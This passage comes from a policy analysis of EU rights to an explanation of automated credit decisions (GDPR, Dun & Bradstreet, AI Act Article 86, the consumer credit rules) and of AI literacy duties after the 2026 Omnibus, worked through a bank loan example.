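Some harms are easier to prevent without explanations. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* cites researchers who prefer rigorous validation of medical AI as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. Once the bank's analyst has found that the model handles career breaks poorly, the provider can correct the fault for everyone, whereas an officer with an explanation has to notice it in every file.

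The bank can test whether explanations help its officers by showing explanations to a random half of the team and putting seeded errors in both groups' files. To reliably detect a rise in the hit rate from 40% to 50%, it would need about 400 seeded errors in each group, or roughly 133 hours of reading in total. It should also re-examine both groups' overrides and compare their false override rates.

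## The right of affected people to an explanation

A refused loan applicant can only try to persuade the bank to change its decision, whereas a loan officer who sees a faulty explanation can override the model herself. The applicant therefore needs to learn what to dispute and how. EU law gives her several rights to an explanation, and which ones she can use depends on the type of decision, the type of loan and the date.

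### What the GDPR offers

The GDPR's information rights apply most clearly to solely automated decisions. Articles 13 and 14 require the bank to tell people in advance that it decides automatically, give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely consequences. Article 15(1)(h) lets an applicant ask for the same information at any time, including after a refusal. The bank normally has a month to answer and can't charge a fee.

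The applicant can then use her rights under Article 22(3) to obtain human intervention and contest the decision, but the article doesn't specify how thorough the new review must be. Radtke's *Right to explanation* lists the nature of this right to contest as an open question.

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR guarantees information about the logic behind a decision "at least" when the decision is solely automated. A court could extend this right to decisions that a loan officer genuinely reviewed, but a loan applicant cannot count on that. Either way, she can obtain a copy of her data and have errors corrected.

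### The dispute over whether this was a right to explanation

Recital 71 of the GDPR mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". However, recitals are not binding, and Article 22(3) omits explanation from its list of safeguards. *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (Goodman and Flaxman, 2016) nevertheless predicted that people would be able to demand an explanation.

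Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017). They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining one decision. Articles 13 and 14 can only require the general kind, because the company has not yet decided anything when it gives the information. They argued that Article 15 should mean the same because it uses the same words. On this reading, the bank could comply by sending every applicant the same general description of its system.

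Selbst and Powles (2017) argue in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, and a person cannot contest a refusal with only general information. Radtke adds that an access request would be pointless if it produced only what the company had already disclosed, and that the company can give more specific information once it has made its decision.

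### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union settled most of this dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment had found her not creditworthy enough. She asked the company behind the assessment, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, how it had reached this result. It told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed suggested her credit was very good.

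In October 2019, an Austrian federal court held that this was not enough. The ruling became final, but the company supplied nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce it, decided that the company had already met its obligation. The woman went to the administrative court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to say what the company had to disclose. This included her data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

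The Court of Justice held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of its result. The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand either. The person must be able to tell which of her data the company used, and the system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. If the score the company disclosed differed from the one behind the refusal, the company also had to explain why.

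Explanations from some software might not satisfy the words "actually applied". If the bank refused the electrician because of his arrears, a LIME explanation that gives them almost no weight does not describe the principles the bank applied, even if the bank sends it in good faith.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court held that a company can't decide for itself that secrecy outweighs the person's right. The company must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally ruled out access where it would reveal a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores the expert wanted.

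This is a sensible compromise, but the applicant can't check for herself whether the explanation is true, so she has to depend on an authority to do it. The delay also matters. In this dispute over a contract worth €10 a month, more than five years passed between the final Austrian ruling in the woman's favour and the judgment in Luxembourg.

### What Article 86 of the AI Act adds

Article 86 gives the person subject to a decision a separate right to ask the deployer, here the bank, to explain it (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The provider, the software company that built the model, has no such duty under this article. The bank therefore has to secure enough information from the provider to answer, preferably through the contract.

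The right applies only if the deployer took the decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system in one of the areas listed in Annex III. The word "solely" does not appear, so the right also covers refusals that an officer reviewed. Recital 171 is narrower, covering decisions based "mainly" on the output. If courts follow the recital, the bank might argue that it relied mainly on its officers' own reading of the file. An applicant would struggle to disprove this without the information she is asking for.

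The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider them harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. This subjective test favours applicants, because a woman who believes the bank penalised her for taking parental leave doesn't first have to prove discrimination.

She is entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. To explain the system's role, the bank would have to say whether the model recommended a refusal and what the officer did with the recommendation. This requirement, which the GDPR doesn't spell out, is useful to someone who suspects that nobody read her file.

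Several groups of people get nothing from the article:

- Those affected by critical infrastructure systems, such as software that manages the electricity supply, because Article 86 excludes that area of Annex III.
- Patients whose doctors use AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device, because such systems are not in Annex III.
- People affected by systems that the provider has validly exempted as performing minor tasks.
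- People whose case falls under an exception in EU law, or in national law that complies with it.

Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Radtke thinks that after the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling it therefore adds little beyond an explanation of the AI system's role, because almost every AI decision about a person involves automated processing of personal data. Radtke seems to underestimate the word "solely" in the GDPR. If the bank's officers really review each application, the GDPR may not entitle the applicant to an explanation, but Article 86 would.

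The two rights also differ in how strongly the law backs them. A company that breaches people's rights under the GDPR can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover. Article 86 is not among the AI Act provisions that carry fines of up to €15 million, so the penalty depends on each Member State's own rules.

### Whether Article 86 already applies

On paper, the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The law firm A&O Shearman notes in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that everything the Omnibus did not postpone applies from then. The Omnibus, published as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

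But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which sets out which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed part. The bank can argue that no system is legally high-risk until 2 December 2027, so the right does not apply before then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which already names credit scoring, and that lawmakers who wanted to postpone the right could have said so.

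Even if the applicant wins that argument, she faces the transitional rule for older systems in Article 111(2). It protects deployers as well as providers until a system's design changes significantly after the postponed rules start. Those rules have not started, so no system can have met that condition yet. If the bank's model is not yet high-risk, Article 86 doesn't cover it, and if it is, Article 111(2) appears to exempt the bank.

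This second argument has a weakness, because Article 111(2), read literally, would also exempt the bank from the staff literacy duty, which already applies. A court might therefore limit the exemption to the postponed rules. Even then, it would have to find that the bank's system is high-risk before the classification rule applies, so the applicant probably cannot enforce Article 86 against the bank before December 2027. If the bank keeps its model unchanged, she may not be able to enforce it afterwards either.

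Someone who doesn't know that a model scored her application is also unlikely to ask what part it played in the decision. Article 26(11) will require deployers to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system, but that duty is among those postponed.

### The Bulgarian cases

The district court in Sofia has already referred questions about Article 86 to the Court of Justice. In C-806/24, the telecoms company Yettel Bulgaria is suing a customer over unpaid bills. The customer argues that Article 86 covers the company's automatic calculation of fees, according to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington. *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, lists 17 questions, including whether the customer may know which algorithm produced the invoices and whether a court may demand the source code.

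The case appears to be still pending as of early December 2026. The Sofia court sent a second set of questions in a dispute between the same parties (C-502/25), but the Court rejected them as manifestly inadmissible on 18 December 2025, in an order that did not decide the first case. The Sofia court had not supplied enough information, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026).

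In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) wrote in May that neither C-806/24 (Yettel) nor another Bulgarian case could yet succeed on the basis of Article 86. Annex III also does not list the calculation of phone bills, which is at issue in Yettel, and software that multiplies minutes by a tariff may not be AI. The Court could decide the case without saying what a good explanation contains.

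The other case, C-245/25, is a dispute between two insurers in which an expert used software to prepare a report for the court. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, one question is whether the expert must account for every calculation. If so, courts could hardly use commercial software whose makers keep its workings secret, but if not, the software licence might determine how much anyone can find out. The Sofia court also asks whether it may request an interpretation of rules that do not yet apply, and the answer may determine whether the Court of Justice reaches the other questions.

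### Consumer credit and platform work

For most of the bank's applicants, the most useful right is in Article 18 of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The applicant may ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She may also give her view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. If the bank used automated processing and refuses her application, it must tell her about these rights.

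The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but generally excludes mortgages. Because Article 86 applies only where no equivalent right exists, it will probably matter more to people refused a mortgage, a job or a university place than to those refused a car loan.

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 gives the strongest rights to couriers, drivers and others who find work through an app. They can obtain an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and discuss it with a contact person. If the platform suspends or closes their account or refuses to pay them, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. They can then ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account, so the practice for which the Dutch authority fined Uber would also breach this directive.

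| Rule | Decisions covered | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated, with significant effects | Applies |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Credit assessments with automated processing | National rules due to apply since 20 November 2026 |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Taken or supported by a platform's automated system | National rules due by 2 December 2026 |
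| AI Act, Article 86 | Based on the output of most Annex III systems | Formally since 2 August 2026, but probably unusable before 2 December 2027 |

Both directives work through national law. If a country has missed the deadline for implementing a directive, an applicant can't normally enforce it against a private bank, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

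The scope of the GDPR right may also change. MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach* (2025) reports on a pending Austrian case, C-568/25, about an online shop that automatically withholds options such as paying in instalments from customers with poor credit ratings. The Court must decide whether this counts as automated decision-making under the GDPR.

### A specimen answer from the bank

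Suppose the officer misses the employer's letter and the woman who took parental leave is refused. She asks why, and the bank replies:

> We have refused your application for a loan of €8,000. A computer model gave your application a score of 41, and we normally refuse applications below 45. A loan officer then read your file and agreed with the model's recommendation. The score is based mainly on income, debts, payment history and employment. A gap in your employment from March to February, which we found in your payroll records, counted most against you. Without the gap you would have scored 53, and the model would have recommended accepting your application. If any of this is wrong or incomplete, you can write to us. A different loan officer will then read your application without seeing the score and can change the decision. You can also ask for a copy of the data we used or complain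 to the data protection authority.

Margot Kaminski, a law professor quoted in BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that what a company has to disclose depends on what the person is entitled to do with the information: "If one has a right to correction, one needs to see errors."

The woman can confirm that the dates of the gap are correct, but she can't check anything else because the bank has named four broad categories instead of listing the model's 40 inputs. *Dun & Bradstreet* requires that she be able to understand which of her data the bank used, so if the GDPR right applies, the bank should attach a list of all 40 inputs with her values.

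The named data contains no errors to correct, but Article 16 of the GDPR also lets people complete incomplete data by adding a statement. She can have the bank record that the gap was parental leave and that she returned to the same job.

She has a good chance of contesting the refusal. The counterfactual shows that the gap decided the outcome, and she has information about the gap that the model didn't have. She can direct the second officer to the employer's letter on page 30. If the bank had written only that her "overall score did not meet our criteria", she would have had to guess what to argue about.

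The answer falls short of the Consumer Credit Directive only because it doesn't mention the risks. The bank knows that the model is wrong in 5% of cases and can't distinguish parental leave from unemployment. Telling her this would have helped her more than the score did.

For Article 86, the second paragraph of the letter matters most because it describes the model's role. That description is adequate if the officer read the file. If the officer had four minutes and opened only the first ten pages, "read your file and agreed" is misleading. The woman cannot find that out, but an authority could from the logs.

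### What consumer groups want and what companies fear

BEUC, which represents consumer organisations from more than 30 European countries, wants official guidelines under which a bank would send explanations without being asked. A bank that thinks it owes no explanation would have to give its reasons for refusing by a short, fixed deadline. BEUC also wants explanations to help people recognise breaches of the AI Act, such as ineffective human oversight or poor data, and complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85.

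The demand that people receive explanations without having to request them is stronger, since many people with a good case will never ask. The demand that explanations expose breaches is less realistic. A bank that doesn't know its oversight is failing can't disclose it, and one that does know has a strong reason to word its explanation carefully. The authority is better placed to find breaches because it can order the bank to hand over its logs and test results. BEUC argues that *Dun & Bradstreet* should guide the reading of Article 86. Its better argument for this is that both rights exist to help people use their other rights. It also argues that the two laws use the same wording, but they share little more than the word "meaningful".

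Companies that object to explaining more usually cite cost, secrecy and gaming. The cost depends mainly on whether they must explain every decision or only those people ask about. Suppose the bank refuses 3,000 applications a month and an explanation takes an officer 30 minutes. If one refused applicant in 20 asks, the explanations take 75 hours a month. Explaining every refusal would take 1,500 hours, almost as long as the 1,667 hours officers need to read every application. If software drafted the letters and officers spent two minutes checking each, the total would fall to 100 hours, but two minutes is too short for an officer to notice that a fluent draft gives the wrong reason.

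Secrecy is a weaker objection after *Dun & Bradstreet*, at least to answers like the specimen letter. The letter reveals the cut-off and the effect of one input for one person, and a competitor could not rebuild the model from that. A competitor with thousands of such letters might learn more, but an authority or court can now examine that kind of claim case by case.

Gaming means that people who know the criteria change their behaviour to satisfy them. This is often good for a lender, because an applicant who learns that missed payments count against him and starts paying on time has become a better borrower. It is a problem when he can change an input without changing the risk, for instance by stating a different purpose for the loan. The lender could withhold details of such inputs, or stop relying on facts it can't verify. It has less reason to hide the effect of an employment gap that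 it checks against payroll records.

Some companies also worry that people will misuse access requests. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR would let companies refuse requests that abuse the right of access for purposes other than data protection. It gives the example of someone who makes a request hoping it will be refused, so that they can claim compensation. A bank might try to use the same ground to refuse an applicant who wants evidence for a discrimination claim, although *Dun & Bradstreet* treats contesting a decision as a central purpose of the right.

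### Explanation and justification

The specimen answer gives no reason why a gap in employment should count against anyone. In *Beyond Explainability*, Henin and Le Métayer (2021) distinguish explanations, which help someone understand how a decision came about, from justifications, which try to show that the decision was right by an outside standard, such as a law or a lending policy. Telling an applicant that the gap lowered their score by 12 points is an explanation. To justify the deduction, the bank would need evidence that people with such gaps repay less often, and that this also holds for people who return to the same job after parental leave.

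Górski similarly objects that technical explanations often leave consumers with nothing to act on. Malgieri argues in *"Just" Algorithms* (2021) that the GDPR already requires more than explanation, because a company must be able to show that its processing is lawful, fair and accurate. On this view, the bank must justify the deduction as well as report it.

A duty to justify could catch faults that an explanation only describes. If someone at the bank had to write down why employment gaps matter, they might notice that the reason does not apply to parental leave. The work would be manageable. A model with 40 inputs needs about 40 justifications, which the bank could reuse in every letter and revise when the model changes.

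A justification can be convincing and still have nothing to do with the decision. A language model could produce a justification for the refusal based on the woman's debts, even though the gap was the deciding factor in her score. An applicant therefore needs to know which factor mattered before she can judge whether the bank had a good reason to use it. For some factors, the best justification will be that they predict repayment. Lenders may find that sufficient, but an applicant may reasonably object that a pattern among other borrowers is weak evidence about her.

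Neither *Dun & Bradstreet* nor Article 86 clearly requires a justification, but EU equality law sometimes does. If penalising career breaks puts women at a particular disadvantage, the bank must show that the practice serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. But the woman must first present facts that suggest discrimination. She knows one of them, that her leave counted as a gap, only from the bank's letter. She would still need to know how other applicants with career breaks fared, and only the bank has those figures.

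## AI literacy duties and public education about AI

A refused loan applicant can use her rights only if she knows about them, and a loan officer is more likely to catch the model's mistakes if he knows where it tends to go wrong. The AI Act's definition of AI literacy covers both kinds of knowledge, but the literacy duty in Article 4 requires the bank to train only the officer.

Article 4 applies to every AI system, whatever its risk. It therefore covers staff who use the bank's document sorter, which is exempt from the high-risk class, and marketing staff who use a chatbot. In a question-and-answer document from before the Omnibus, reproduced in Sidley's *AI Literacy*, the Commission advises companies whose employees write advertisements with ChatGPT to tell those employees about risks such as hallucination (false statements presented as fact).

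### Article 4 before and after the Omnibus

The original wording is still available in the European Commission's *Article 4*, and the European Union replaced it in July 2026.

| | Original Article 4 | Article 4 since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What organisations must do | Take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy |
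| Level each person must reach | "Sufficient", but undefined | No specific level that the organisation must guarantee |
| Whom they must train | Staff and others who operate or use AI on their behalf | Unchanged |
| What they must consider | People's knowledge and experience, the context, and those on whom they use the system | Unchanged |
| What public authorities must do | Nothing under this article | Support organisations, publish examples and recommend common objectives |

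The law firm A&O Shearman calls the new duty a binding "obligation of means", which requires an organisation to make an effort but not to achieve a particular result. The old duty was already close to this, since it required measures and best efforts. The Commission had also said in earlier answers that organisations didn't have to measure their employees' knowledge.

The difference would matter if training failed. Suppose the bank shows its ten officers a one-hour video about AI, and six of them still can't say whether a score of 0.31 is the chance of repaying or of defaulting. Under the old text, an authority could have argued that these six lacked a sufficient level of literacy. Now the bank can reply that it doesn't have to guarantee anyone's level. The authority would have to criticise the video instead. It could still argue, for instance, that the video ignored the system the officers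 use, because the bank must take the context into account.

It must also consider the people on whom it uses the system, which is a good reason to cover career breaks in the loan officers' training.

### How the EU reached the compromise

In November 2025, the Commission proposed to remove the duty from organisations. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025) quotes the new wording, under which the Commission and Member States "shall encourage" providers and deployers to train their staff. In a December presentation to national governments, circulated as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission said the phrase "sufficient level" was too vague for a duty that could lead to fines. It added that existing training programmes would not be affected, because organisations would still be encouraged to run them.

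Saving money was another reason for the literacy change. According to a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, the Commission estimated that its changes to the AI Act could save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. The literacy change accounted for €222.75 million of this, more than any other change. This estimate is hard to reconcile with the claim that existing programmes would continue, unless nearly all the savings came from paperwork. The Commission had not carried out a separate impact assessment, which might have clarified where the savings would come from.

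Telecoms associations supported the change, while the consumer organisation BEUC and the Standing Committee of European Doctors opposed it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, and the EDPS also opposed it. *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) argues that literacy helps people who develop or use AI to think critically about it and protect fundamental rights, and that merely encouraging literacy would undermine that purpose. It says that if organisations found the duty unclear, the Commission could issue guidance and leave the duty in place. In their press release, the EDPB and EDPS wrote that any new task for governments should "complement, not replace" the responsibilities of the organisations that develop and use AI.

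National governments disagreed about how to divide the work. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects their responses from February:

- Slovenia wanted to keep a binding duty, so that everyone who works with AI would know its limits and its possible effects on human rights.
- Estonia preferred that governments help organisations, especially small ones, instead of taking over the task.
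- Poland asked the Commission for guidelines, training materials and funding.
- Portugal worried that countries would set different standards, and found the draft unclear about supervision.
- Sweden wanted the text to specify that the new task would be budget-neutral.

The Council adopted its position on 13 March 2026 and Parliament followed on 26 March, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). The Council favoured encouraging AI literacy, while Parliament wanted to keep the duty on organisations, as its committees had agreed on 18 March (law.co.il's *EU Advances Simplification of the AI Act* (2026)). Parliament's version still required a "sufficient level" of literacy, the law firm GVZH notes. In the deal of 6 May, Parliament kept a binding duty, but the Council got the "sufficient level" requirement removed.

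According to the recitals of the Omnibus, lawmakers softened the wording because a strict duty would not suit every kind of organisation and would burden smaller companies in particular, and because literacy should be a priority whether or not the law threatens sanctions. The point about small companies is fair, since a hairdresser who answers booking requests with a chatbot may need only half an hour of instruction and could easily spend longer finding out what the law requires. The compliance burden is a weaker reason to relax the duty for a bank that makes 10,000 loan decisions a month. Lawmakers could have kept the stronger wording for high-risk uses and relaxed it for the rest.

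The new wording, "support the development", is also still vague about how much training the bank must provide, although it makes a fine less likely if the training proves inadequate. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that much will depend on the examples and recommendations that public authorities now have to produce.

### What the bank's training might contain

Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) gives practical, non-binding advice in *AI literacy*. An organisation should first work out who uses which AI system and for what purpose, then design measures to fit, and then record, evaluate and update them. The agency suggests building up the content in three stages.

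| Stage | Suggested content | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic understanding | Terms, main technologies, general opportunities and risks | Everyone who uses AI learns why a system can be wrong even when its output looks certain |
| 2. Advanced literacy | The organisation's role, the technology it uses, specific risks and legal classification | Officers learn the 5% error rate, the meaning of the score and the model's problem with career breaks |
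| 3. Role-specific training | Technical, legal or ethical topics for each job | Officers practise on closed files, and the analyst learns to compare error rates between groups |

The last stage matters most for oversight, because it lets officers practise finding errors. An officer can work through 48 closed files in a day. If 5% of the recommendations were wrong, as in real work, the officer would encounter only two or three errors. A trainer would probably want more, perhaps 12.

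Training in which a quarter of the recommendations are wrong can teach officers to override too often. At that error rate, an officer should override whenever the file looks at least three times as typical of a wrong recommendation as of a right one. In real work, the threshold is 19 times. If the bank's weaker officers, whose sensitivity (d′) is 1.80, kept using the training threshold at work, they would catch 61% of the model's errors but wrongly reverse about 6.5% of its correct recommendations. The bank would then make about 815 mistakes a month, compared with 500 if nobody reviewed anything. The trainer should therefore tell officers the real error rate and end the course with a realistic mix of files.

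Training each of the ten officers for two days would take 160 hours, about a tenth of the time they spend reading files in one month. The bank would have to repeat some of the training whenever the provider changed the model.

The law requires neither certificates nor a special AI officer. The Bundesnetzagentur recommends recording the content, length and participants of each course, because a lack of literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if someone suffers harm. The results of a seeded-error test would give an authority better evidence of what officers had learned than attendance records, which show only that they were present.

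National authorities have been able to enforce Article 4 since August 2026, and penalties depend on national law. The Commission's answers, as reproduced by Sidley, suggest that a penalty is more likely if there is proof that poor training led to an incident. People who suffer harm may be able to sue under national law, but the AI Act gives them no right to compensation.

### The stricter rule for overseers

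Article 26 separately requires deployers of high-risk systems to choose overseers who are competent and trained. The new sentence saying that no one's level of AI literacy has to be guaranteed limits only the duty in Article 4. If six of the bank's officers still couldn't interpret the score after their training, the bank might comply with Article 4 but would have trouble complying with Article 26 if it made them overseers. The Commission also warns in its answers that relying only on the provider's instructions is not enough for high-risk systems.

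The draft that the Council of the EU circulated in February 2026 included a paragraph stating that the softer literacy rule did not affect the training duty in Article 26. Austria wanted to go further by linking training to all the duties of providers and deployers of high-risk systems. The final Article 4 contains no such paragraph, but it does not weaken Article 26.

Because of the transitional rule for older systems, Article 26 may never apply to the bank's current model if the bank keeps it unchanged. Article 4 would then be the AI Act's only training requirement for the officers who oversee the model.

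### Who has to teach the applicants

No organisation has to teach affected persons about AI, and the Act's definition of AI literacy only partly applies to them. It covers becoming aware of risks and possible harm, which is relevant to a loan applicant, but also making "an informed deployment of AI systems", which she doesn't do.

According to the Commission's answers, the "other persons" whom an organisation must train can include contractors, service providers and even clients. This is unlikely to help a borrower, because a client counts only if they operate or use the system on the organisation's behalf, and the woman who applied for a loan only received the system's result. The Commission believes Article 4 protects affected persons indirectly, because trained staff apply the Act's other rules better.

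Recital 20 is not enforceable, since recitals are not binding, but it gives public authorities a role in informing the wider public. Affected persons should know enough to understand how AI-assisted decisions will affect them. According to the unofficial copy by Springlex (2024), the European Artificial Intelligence Board, made up of representatives of the Member States, should help the Commission promote public awareness of AI's benefits and risks, and of people's safeguards and rights. The Commission and Member States should also encourage voluntary codes of conduct on literacy, but these are for people who develop, operate or use AI.

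The new Article 4 places duties on public authorities, but only to help organisations. The Commission and Member States must support providers and deployers, particularly small and medium-sized ones, and the Commission must publish practical examples. The Board must adopt recommendations with common objectives. Fully meeting these duties would improve the courses for the bank's officers, but its applicants might still learn nothing.

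A sentence in the Council's February draft mentioned wider measures for "learners, students, and citizens at different ages". The final recital omits it but still describes literacy as something that starts in education, continues throughout life and should reach affected persons. The recital also suggests that authorities draw on the EU's digital skills framework for citizens and on a framework for AI literacy in schools. One reason for this restraint is that the EU treaties leave the content of teaching to the Member States.

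### Why public education might help

The rights to an explanation and to complain are of little use to an applicant who doesn't know that a model was involved or that there is an authority to complain to. If a bank relies on her explicit consent to automate the decision, she can only make a real choice if she understands what she is agreeing to.

Public knowledge about AI might help correct errors that human reviewers miss. The bank's weaker officers miss 300 of the model's 500 errors. Suppose half of those 300 are wrongful refusals. If one in five of these 150 applicants suspects that a model was involved, half of those ask for an explanation, and 40% of those who ask get the decision corrected, the bank corrects six refusals a month. If public education doubled the share who suspect a model, the bank would correct 12.

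If the bank told every refused applicant about the model, the number would rise to 30. One sentence in a letter would therefore achieve more than a large improvement in general awareness. As national laws implement the Consumer Credit Directive, refused applicants should receive such a sentence for most consumer loans. General education matters more where people get no such notice, and it could help with the later steps, since people who know their rights are more likely to ask and may argue their case better.

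The other argument for public education is that voters need some idea of the risks to judge parliaments' decisions about how much oversight to require and when the rules should start. Ben Green's proposal to make government algorithms subject to democratic approval, described earlier, rests on the same assumption. The Bundesnetzagentur lists "democratic control" among the aims of AI literacy, a phrase that also appears in recital 20. Voters would benefit more from knowing that a person who signs off on a system's decisions may catch few of its errors, so that a politician's promise of "human oversight" doesn't reassure them too easily, than from knowing how a neural network works, which they don't need for this purpose.

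Few people will read an impact assessment of a welfare algorithm. Journalists and consumer groups will probably do most of the reading, and public education would help mainly by enabling the public to understand what they report.

### Does it shift the burden onto individuals?

The main objection is that a lack of public knowledge did not cause the harm. The bank chose the model, profits from it and holds the data needed to test it. Responding to a wrongful refusal by asking applicants to understand AI better makes them do unpaid quality control for the bank.

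Educating applicants is also an inefficient way to prevent errors. A one-hour course for every applicant would take 10,000 hours a month, while two days of training for every officer would take 160 hours once. If that training raised the share of errors officers catch from 40% to 50% without adding false overrides, they would correct 50 more errors a month, and applicants would not have to do anything. This would also benefit people with little time, poor language skills or no internet access, who are the least likely to take a course or write a complaint.

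In *Against Financial-Literacy Education* (2008), the law professor Lauren Willis similarly argued that financial education can make consumers more confident without making them more capable. She also argued that it encourages people to blame those who make bad choices, and distracts from regulating the companies that sell bad products. AI literacy education could likewise lead an official to blame a refused applicant for not knowing to object.

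Defenders of public education can reply that it need not replace legal duties, because the bank has the same duties under the AI Act and the GDPR however well informed its applicants are. Public education also compares better on cost than it first appears, because a person who learns to question an automated decision can use that knowledge with employers, landlords and public offices as well as with a bank. And the rights to an explanation and to complain will have little effect on how companies behave unless people use them.

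This reply holds as long as the duties on organisations are in force. Because the AI Act's oversight rules have been postponed, the law currently requires knowledge before it requires effective control. The EDPB and EDPS's comment about the staff duty also applies here. Education can supplement organisations' duties with little risk, but it is a poor reason to postpone or relax them.

### What existing programmes teach

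Public programmes vary widely in how much they teach about risks and rights. Many focus on how AI works or how to use it, which helps people at work but is less useful to someone who has been refused a loan.

The best-known course for the general public is Finland's *Elements of AI*. The University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor launched it in 2018 as a free course to teach 1% of Finns the basics. Finland later paid for versions in the EU's other official languages. More than a million people worldwide have signed up, though this overstates the course's reach because many people who start a free online course don't finish it. Five of its six chapters explain what AI is and how methods such as machine learning work, and the last covers social effects, including bias and privacy. A person who completes the course should understand why a model can treat a career break as unemployment,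 but the course doesn't teach them how to contest the result.

Germany's publicly funded AI Campus offers courses more closely tied to the law. Its *EU AI Act* (2026) recommends two free courses to organisations that must comply with Article 4: an introduction to AI and *EU AI Act Essentials*. Anyone interested in the rules can learn from the second, although AI Campus presents both as help for employers. data.europa.eu describes the Commission's collection of literacy practices, which is also meant to help organisations learn from each other, although copying one of these practices doesn't prove that an organisation complies.

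In May 2025, the European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a draft of the schools framework that the Omnibus mentions, with the final version planned for 2026. The framework divides AI literacy into engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it. Engaging with AI is the most relevant to affected persons, because pupils learn to recognise where AI plays a role and to judge whether to accept its output. The framework is voluntary, so its reach depends on how many countries and schools build it into their lessons.

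The OECD also plans to assess media and AI literacy in 2029 as part of PISA, its international study of 15-year-olds. Pupils will have to judge how far they can trust what they find in a simulated online environment. The results should allow comparisons between countries, though not before 2030. However, judging whether a video is genuine is a different skill from questioning a credit score, and a country could do well on the test without teaching pupils anything about their rights.

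UNESCO, the United Nations' education agency, published separate AI frameworks for students and teachers in 2024. Ethics is one of four areas in the student framework, along with a human-centred mindset, AI techniques and system design. That gives risks more weight than they get in a typical course on using AI tools. UNESCO can only advise governments, which each decide what to adopt.

In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order on AI education in April 2025 that set up a White House task force and a national AI competition for students, and called for more teacher training. Its main aim is to keep the country competitive by preparing young people to use and create AI. That preparation can include critical understanding of AI, but the order doesn't focus on people's rights when an AI system makes a decision about them.

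Asian governments have often moved faster to put AI into classrooms. Schools in Beijing have had to teach at least eight hours of AI a year since September 2025. Singapore offers primary and secondary schools optional modules of five to ten hours in which pupils experiment with AI tools. South Korea began to introduce textbooks with built-in AI in March 2025, but its parliament took away their status as official textbooks that August, after teachers and parents objected. Pupils can use AI tools like the Korean textbooks every day without learning about AI itself or finding out that a similar system might one day assess their loan applications.

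A lesson for affected persons could be short. Pupils or adults might read the bank's refusal letter, work out which facts the model had used, find the error about parental leave and write a reply asking for a new review. They would need very little computer science but accurate information about the law, which changes quickly. A course written in early 2026 might have taught students that they would have a right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act from August. The Commission had already told governments, in a presentation circulated by the Council of the EU, that this right would have no practical effect while the high-risk rules were on hold. For now, the lesson would have to refer borrowers to the GDPR and their country's consumer credit law instead.

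## Evidence on what AI literacy changes

Most studies of AI literacy measure outcomes such as what people know about AI or how much they think they know, which are easier to measure than changes in what people do. But teaching borrowers about loan refusal letters protects them only if they later question a refusal they would otherwise have accepted, and training loan officers protects borrowers only if the officers catch more of the model's errors without also reversing many more of its correct recommendations.

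### Self-ratings and tests

On a self-rating scale, people rate how well they understand and use AI, while on a test they answer questions that have right answers. A loan officer who confidently mistakes a 0.31 chance of repayment for a chance of default could score well on the scale and badly on the test.

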